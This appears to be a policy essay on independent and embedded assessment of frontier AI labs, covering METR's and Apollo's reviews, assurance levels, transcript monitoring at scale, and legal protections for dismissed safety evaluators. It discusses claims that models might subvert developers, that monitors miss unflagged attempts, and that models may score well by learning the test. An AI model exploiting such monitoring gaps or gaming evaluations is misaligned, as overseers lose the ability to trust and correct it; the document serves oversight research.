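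METR had much more information for its next review, including extensive non-public data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe had been low. But it thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That disagreement is more useful to evaluators than a general complaint about rigour, because crossing a threshold is supposed to have consequences. The extra access may explain why METR's disagreement was more specific this time, although this review also covered a different risk from the October one.

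All of this came too late to affect a launch. METR published its November review 113 days after the date it assessed. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later. An embedded assessor should be faster, because nobody has to assemble a document package first, but no embedded team has yet published a finding before a release.

METR has also tried separating its reviews from launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to several companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. It plans to repeat the review periodically. A lab can't rush such a review to meet a launch date. But the companies approved which private information METR could disclose, and a dispute over a launch could easily arise between reviews.

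### How much is a reviewer's agreement worth?

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in the 2025 pilot and again in its reviews of May, October and November 2026. Anthropic may have been right each time, and METR gave its own reasons for agreeing. But a reviewer's agreement is informative only if the reviewer would probably have disagreed if the company had been wrong.

A reviewer's access matters even when the verdict stays the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true risk is higher than a lab says. The reviewer agrees with the lab 95% of the time when the lab is right, and 60% of the time when it is wrong, because the evidence of danger is hard to find. The reviewer's agreement then lowers the chance that the lab is wrong only from 10% to about 6.6% (0.06 / 0.915). If better access cut the 60% to 20%, agreement would lower it to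 about 2.3%.

So far, the outside reviewers' criticisms have been more useful than their verdicts. METR told Anthropic which survey questions were badly worded and which tests would give earlier warning. Internal evaluators may have been asking for some of the same changes.

### Testing a lab's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded assessors focus on verifying or disproving the developer's own safety claims and publish the result. The paper borrows many of its ideas from auditing in other industries and describes them as a minimal starting point. Apollo warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if the lab gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

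OpenAI organises its assessments in a similar way. A safety claim, as Constantin explains the company's definition, is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and it should name its own conditions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Apollo is to assess four claims at OpenAI:

1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers.
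2. Strong tests do not provoke it into doing so.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI would be able to tell.

To test the first claim, Apollo can examine versions of a model saved at different points in training, the training data, and records of what OpenAI changed. If OpenAI had rewarded answers that hid a shortcut, the data might show it. To test the third, Apollo can look at what OpenAI's monitors flagged, but an attempt that no monitor flagged would be much harder to find, so Apollo's answer on the third claim depends partly on the fourth.

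Working from specific claims gives everyone a clear question and makes an unwelcome answer harder for a lab to dismiss. But the lab chooses the claims, and none of these four would lead Apollo to ask whether an evaluator had requested more time. OpenAI does want assessors to check whether its teams followed the conditions of a safety case, so it could fix this by adding a claim about its own process, such as that the evaluators got the time they asked for and the decision-makers read their report unedited. An assessor with access to the report, the minutes and the evaluators could probably check that in a day or two.

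Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to "verify" or "audit" claims about losing control of AI. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. She would rather have companies publish the evidence so that many people could argue about it and standards could develop. Her objection is strong against a report that certifies a model as safe, but much weaker against a claim about process, such as a claim that a manager turned down a week of testing.

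### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how hard an assessor looked. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors took up this problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define such an audit as a rigorous check by outsiders, with deep and secure access to private information, on a developer's safety and security claims and on its systems and practices. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

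- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, roughly the best of existing practice.
- Level 2 looks further into the company itself and uses more private information. Brundage and colleagues see it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 requires longer and deeper access, so that the auditor takes less on trust.
- Level 4 is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and could support an international treaty.

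On this scale, OpenAI's pilots look like level 1 with unusually good access, since they are short and each covers a limited subject. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has the breadth and duration that level 2 would need, if METR's staff really can go where they like. Neither comes close to level 4. Anthropic prepared the transcripts it meant to share with METR in August and accidentally overlooked some. It would be much easier for a company to leave out transcripts on purpose.

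The levels would help most if labs and assessors printed them on every report. "Independently assessed" could describe either a six-week review of selected records or a year of unrestricted access, and an executive or reporter won't always check which.

### Six people and nine million transcripts

Embedded teams are tiny compared with the amount of material they have to examine. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. If METR's six people each read 200 transcripts every working day, they would need about 30 years to finish the flagged ones. In a month they could read 24,000, which would give them less than a 0.3% chance of coming across any particular bad transcript.

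Assessors therefore have to rely on software to search the transcripts. If they use the lab's monitors, they will miss whatever those monitors miss. Transluce negotiated the right to run some of its own tools and evaluations at OpenAI. An assessor could also test the lab's search by planting a few known examples of bad behaviour among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

Following a finding through the lab takes far less labour. The 52% case involves comparing three or four documents and interviewing perhaps five people, and even a company that launches a model every month would produce only a few dozen such documents a year. Six people could comfortably handle that, but they may not want to, since researchers who join METR or Apollo usually prefer studying models to reading minutes. A lab that wanted to protect its evaluators could ask for one team member with audit training.

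### Who else would METR work with?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the job under the rules for financial auditors. The article also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

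Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, in which the company gave up its veto over METR's reports. That addressed part of the complaint, and METR's published criticisms don't suggest favouritism. But friendship usually biases an assessor in less obvious ways. An assessor who eats lunch with the evaluators' boss may accept an explanation that a stranger would have checked. The people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them mostly know each other, so a strict rule against social ties might exclude everyone qualified. Disclosing ties and rotating assessors would be more realistic, and a lab could bring in a second assessor from outside that circle to repeat some of the work.

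Relying on the lab's invitation probably threatens assessors' independence more than friendship does. Transluce is running a six-week pilot and hopes to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, on terms it hasn't yet settled with OpenAI. It takes no fee, so it has no payment to lose. But access to OpenAI's internal models is very valuable to a research group, and a harsh report in January could make the next agreement harder to get. The factories in Gujarat had similar leverage over auditors who wanted to be hired again.

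METR depends on both companies, so it can compare them, and a lab that threw it out would be conspicuous if its rival didn't. But METR's habits and blind spots also affect the oversight of both. Goodfire has a different conflict, because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but it is still awkward for it to assess a company that might one day own it.

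These pressures have not yet been tested in a case where the lab had much to lose. A company that believes its risks are low loses little by inviting critics in. If the risks were high and a large launch depended on the assessment, the company would have a much stronger reason to pick a friendly assessor or let an agreement lapse. A long fixed term would help, as would a promise to publish the reason if the lab ended the agreement early.

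### Assessors who can't stop a launch

Anthropic compares METR's staff with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work, but a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't ask her to leave. METR can tell Anthropic's executives that they are making a mistake, and can say so in public afterwards. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to release a model.

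OpenAI's assessors don't have a veto either, but Transluce has access to a committee of directors that does. The committee will get Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can go to it directly if talks with executives fail. OpenAI's published framework doesn't give the company's own evaluators an equivalent right. A good embedded assessor could therefore take an evaluator's complaint to directors the evaluator can't easily reach, provided the rules let the two of them talk.

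Giving assessors a full veto would probably backfire while labs choose them. A company would invite only assessors it expected to be lenient, and it might not renew its agreement with one who blocked a launch. A narrower power would be safer. If an assessor confirmed in writing that the evaluators had asked for more time and been refused, the notice could go straight to the directors and hold the launch for five working days, which is the week the evaluators wanted in the 52% case.

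## What protects an evaluator from dismissal or silencing?

Outside assessors get much of their information from a lab's own staff, who can lose their jobs for talking to them. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom handled relations with METR. The two sides still dispute whether OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns or for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

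### Three researchers and three explanations

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can spot a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra and related models. He was also METR's technical point of contact when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had helped with that investigation too. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that a petition for pacing drew 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

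Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the investigation began after The Information published an article in September about a design in Astra that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to see. OpenAI reportedly suspected a leak, and its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

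Each of the three described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing, Huo reports.
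- Wang wrote that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she told the executive "within minutes" when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays her account from TechCrunch.

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to The Information and said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissal to end METR's work there or narrow its access. OpenAI kept METR as one of the four embedded assessors it announced in November, but on narrower terms than Sam Altman's pledge had suggested. Nobody outside the company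 knows whether the dismissals affected those terms.

### What OpenAI has said and left out

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Huo that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, a research leader praised the researchers' work, agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

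By the end of October the company had not disclosed which policies the three had broken, what information was involved or who had received it. It also hadn't said whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs, or whether the directors' safety committee knew beforehand. On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman, asking him to answer several of these questions by 13 November and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. But their letter can't compel an answer. Constantin reports that Casar had written to OpenAI before, and that the lawmakers complained that its reply in August left out the two employees who had warned executives about weak monitoring.

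OpenAI had grounds for concern. Someone had apparently leaked a model design, and a few weeks earlier police had arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could clear the person who sent them. And employers often say little about dismissals, to protect privacy and avoid lawsuits. But OpenAI removed two people who had helped outsiders investigate its worst safety incident, and by Korbak's account it would not tell him what he had done wrong.

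Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have been less forgiving because of who they were.

OpenAI has dismissed safety staff for stated reasons that would justify dismissal if true, but that the public can't check. In April 2024 the company fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

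### A rule that almost anyone could break

A lab has to be able to dismiss evaluators who leak, because they handle instructions that could help someone make a weapon and know about unreleased designs that rivals would pay for. A lab that couldn't punish leaks would also be foolish to let outside assessors in. But an evaluator who regularly talks to outsiders can easily break a broadly worded confidentiality rule.

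Suppose an evaluator sends an assessor 50 messages a week, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing something arguably confidential. After six months, or 1,300 messages, there is a 73% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.999¹³⁰⁰). A manager who wanted to get rid of the evaluator could then search the messages and find a genuine breach. A manager who only wanted to stop leaks would cite the same message, so no one can tell from the breach alone which motive led to the dismissal.

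### Making a dismissal harder to misuse

An agreed list of what staff may tell outside assessors would prevent some of these disputes. Evaluators could always share test results, refused requests for time, and their own disagreements with a finding. They would need permission to discuss a model's design, and could never share its weights or instructions for making a weapon. The lab would provide a messaging account that keeps every message, so the record could also clear an evaluator who was wrongly accused. OpenAI seems to have had no such list last summer, since the three wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Writing policies during an emergency is understandable, but unsettled policies are a poor basis for punishing someone who misjudged what they could share.

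A short list of what staff may share could also silence them if the lab banned everything else. An evaluator allowed to share only final scores couldn't mention that a manager had refused to give her a week. The items that staff may always share therefore matter more than the prohibitions.

A lab could be required to give written reasons for dismissing an evaluator, identifying the rule, the act, the date and the evidence. The lab would then have to commit to an explanation before a journalist or judge asked for one, and could not substitute a better one later. Its lawyers may resist the requirement for that reason. Someone must also have the power to reject the reasons, since a legal right to detailed reasons did not save the inspectors general from dismissal.

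At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could be required to approve the dismissal of anyone who had filed an unfavourable finding or worked with outside assessors in the past year. If OpenAI dismissed 5% of its roughly 200 safety staff each year, the committee would review at most ten cases annually. The most useful question it could ask would be how management had treated other employees who did what the dismissed person was accused of. If a dozen employees had used disappearing messages and only the three who pressed for more outside scrutiny lost their jobs, the committee would have reason to doubt management's explanation.

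The committee would depend on management for much of the evidence, and its members might have their own conflicts of interest. According to the open letter, OpenAI board members had coordinated with Balesni on monitorability and supported his work. That involvement would have made them better suited to give evidence in his case than to decide it.

A review achieves little if the evaluator has already left. Korbak says security staff walked him out of the building after his meeting. A 30-day cooling period would delay the dismissal while the committee reviewed it. The lab could still immediately cut off a suspected leaker's access to model weights and code, but the evaluator would stay on the payroll, finish any pending report on a supervised computer, and be free to talk to the directors. In the 52% case, the launch is 14 days away, so management could not remove the evaluator before then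 by dismissing her.

When an evaluator leaves, the lab could also notify the outside assessors who had worked with her within a day and let them speak to her. The notice could omit the reason to protect her privacy. Most notices would concern ordinary departures, and an assessor would need only a short call to find out whether she had left a finding unfinished. This is the easiest of the five remedies to carry out, but only the directors' review could save an evaluator's job.

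### The agreements that followed people out of the door

Until 2024, OpenAI could also silence former employees. It asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left without signing. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI said it would not take them.

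In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They asked AI companies to let staff raise risks internally and in public without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered them little protection, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and few laws then governed the risks of AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details of what had gone wrong. The criticism was fair, but confidentiality agreements made it hard for them to give those details.

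In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). They alleged that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegal (Press Herald, 2024). On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman (Whistleblower Network News). OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and a channel for whistleblowers, and the senators asked whether OpenAI followed those practices itself (Office of Senator Schatz).

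### Which law covers a misread threshold?

Suppose the evaluator in the 52% case thinks the safety committee misread the result when it wrote "no clear crossing", and she wants to tell someone with the power to intervene. Nobody lied or, as far as she knows, broke a law. California and the European Union have relevant laws, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025.

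| | California's frontier AI act | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the EU's AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
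| Who may hear it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Federal officials, Congress, or someone at the company with authority over the matter |
| A misread threshold | Doubtful, unless the lab broke a firm rule in its own framework | Arguable | The best fit, if the danger is specific enough |

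California's act clearly covers the evaluator, since her job is to assess catastrophic risks. Other staff might have to argue that they are covered. Wang, for example, was a program manager, according to Forlini, although co-leading the safety cases would have helped her claim. The act's general definition of a catastrophic risk covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An evaluator would struggle to show that a score of 52%, whose margin of error spans the threshold, reveals a "specific and substantial" danger of that size.

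She might do better by alleging that the lab breached its own safety framework. The act requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking one can also break the law. If the lab had promised to treat any score it couldn't distinguish from the threshold as a crossing, reporting such a score as "no clear crossing" would break that promise. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves unclear results to "holistic judgment", so even a bad judgment would comply. A vaguer framework therefore gives evaluators less legal protection.

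The list of permitted recipients also seriously limits this part of the act, because it includes neither METR nor a researcher at Redwood. Even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, this part would probably not protect him.

For reports that do qualify, the act's protections are fairly strong. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case is under way.

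Anonymity will not hide the evaluator very well in the 52% case, because perhaps five people know that management refused the extra week. A quarterly report to directors could also arrive more than two months after the launch.

The EU directive covers more people and allows more kinds of report. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and reduce large-scale risks, so an evaluator could argue that her company left such a risk unaddressed by misreading a threshold. She would need reasonable grounds for believing this, but would not have to be right. She could go straight to the authorities, and the EU AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. If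 her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had another reason.

Where an evaluator works may matter more than any of this. EU countries put the directive into effect through their own employment laws. An evaluator in Paris or Dublin can rely on those laws, but one at a lab's San Francisco headquarters probably can't, even if the lab sells the same model in Europe.

The American bill would suit her case best, because it covers a failure to respond appropriately to a danger even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these rights or force complaints into private arbitration. A dismissed employee could win reinstatement and double back pay. But she would have to show that the danger was substantial and specific, and the bill would not protect what she told an outside assessor. If Congress doesn't pass it before its current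 term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### A way to disagree without accusing anyone

The labs' own channels share a weakness with these laws, because they mainly exist for reporting broken rules. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report non-compliance and protection from retaliation, and said that no agreement would stop former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, and an evaluator who thinks they judged badly has no breach to report. She would do better to add her objection to the staff criticism that accompanies Anthropic's risk reports.

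OpenAI's framework likewise lets employees report suspected violations or raise concerns about how the company applies it. That wording is broad enough to cover a concern that the company misread a threshold. But according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked in October how it protects employees who raise safety concerns.

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who believes that the agency has reached the wrong technical conclusion can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of people who did not make the original decision reviews it, and the employee can propose one of its members. A senior official then has to answer in writing. The employee doesn't have to allege misconduct, so filing an opinion is less of an attack on a manager than a whistleblower's complaint would be.

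A lab could run a faster version. In the 52% case, two evaluators from other teams and an outside virologist could decide within three working days whether "no clear crossing" was a reasonable reading. Management could reject their answer, but only in writing and before the launch. The procedure would also help the lab, because evaluators are sometimes wrong, and a careful answer might satisfy them.

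### Punishments that leave the job intact

A manager who can't dismiss an evaluator can still reassign her, give her computing time to another team or stop inviting her to launch meetings. Managers also do these things for ordinary reasons, so these decisions are hard to challenge. When OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from Preparedness to AI reasoning, the public couldn't tell whether the move was a promotion, a punishment or a sensible use of a good researcher.

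Limits on publication can also be informal. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He was describing the atmosphere at a company he had left, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

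The EU directive's examples of retaliation include some of these punishments, such as transferring someone's duties, withholding a promotion and giving a bad performance review. The directive doesn't name the loss of computing time or a place in a meeting, but its list is not exhaustive. An employee would still have to notice the loss, and someone whom managers have quietly dropped from a meeting may not know that it took place.

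Lost computing time is the easiest of these to detect, since the lab's systems record it. Cutting computing time can also backfire on managers by making the launch harder to approve, if the evaluators have registered a strict test plan. Under the registered plan for the 52% case, the model had to average below 46.4% over five runs to be clear of the threshold. If managers cut the computing budget so that the evaluators can do only two runs, the margin of error grows and the model has to average below 44.3%. Without such a rule, the cut would only weaken the evaluators' evidence.

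Someone has to look for a pattern in reassignments and missed meetings to tell whether they are retaliation. A lab could log every change to the evaluators' duties, manager, pay, computing time and access to meetings for 90 days after an unfavourable finding, and send the log to the directors' safety committee. One reassignment would mean little, but if evaluators changed jobs twice as often after bad results as after good ones over several years of launches, the directors would have reason to ask why.
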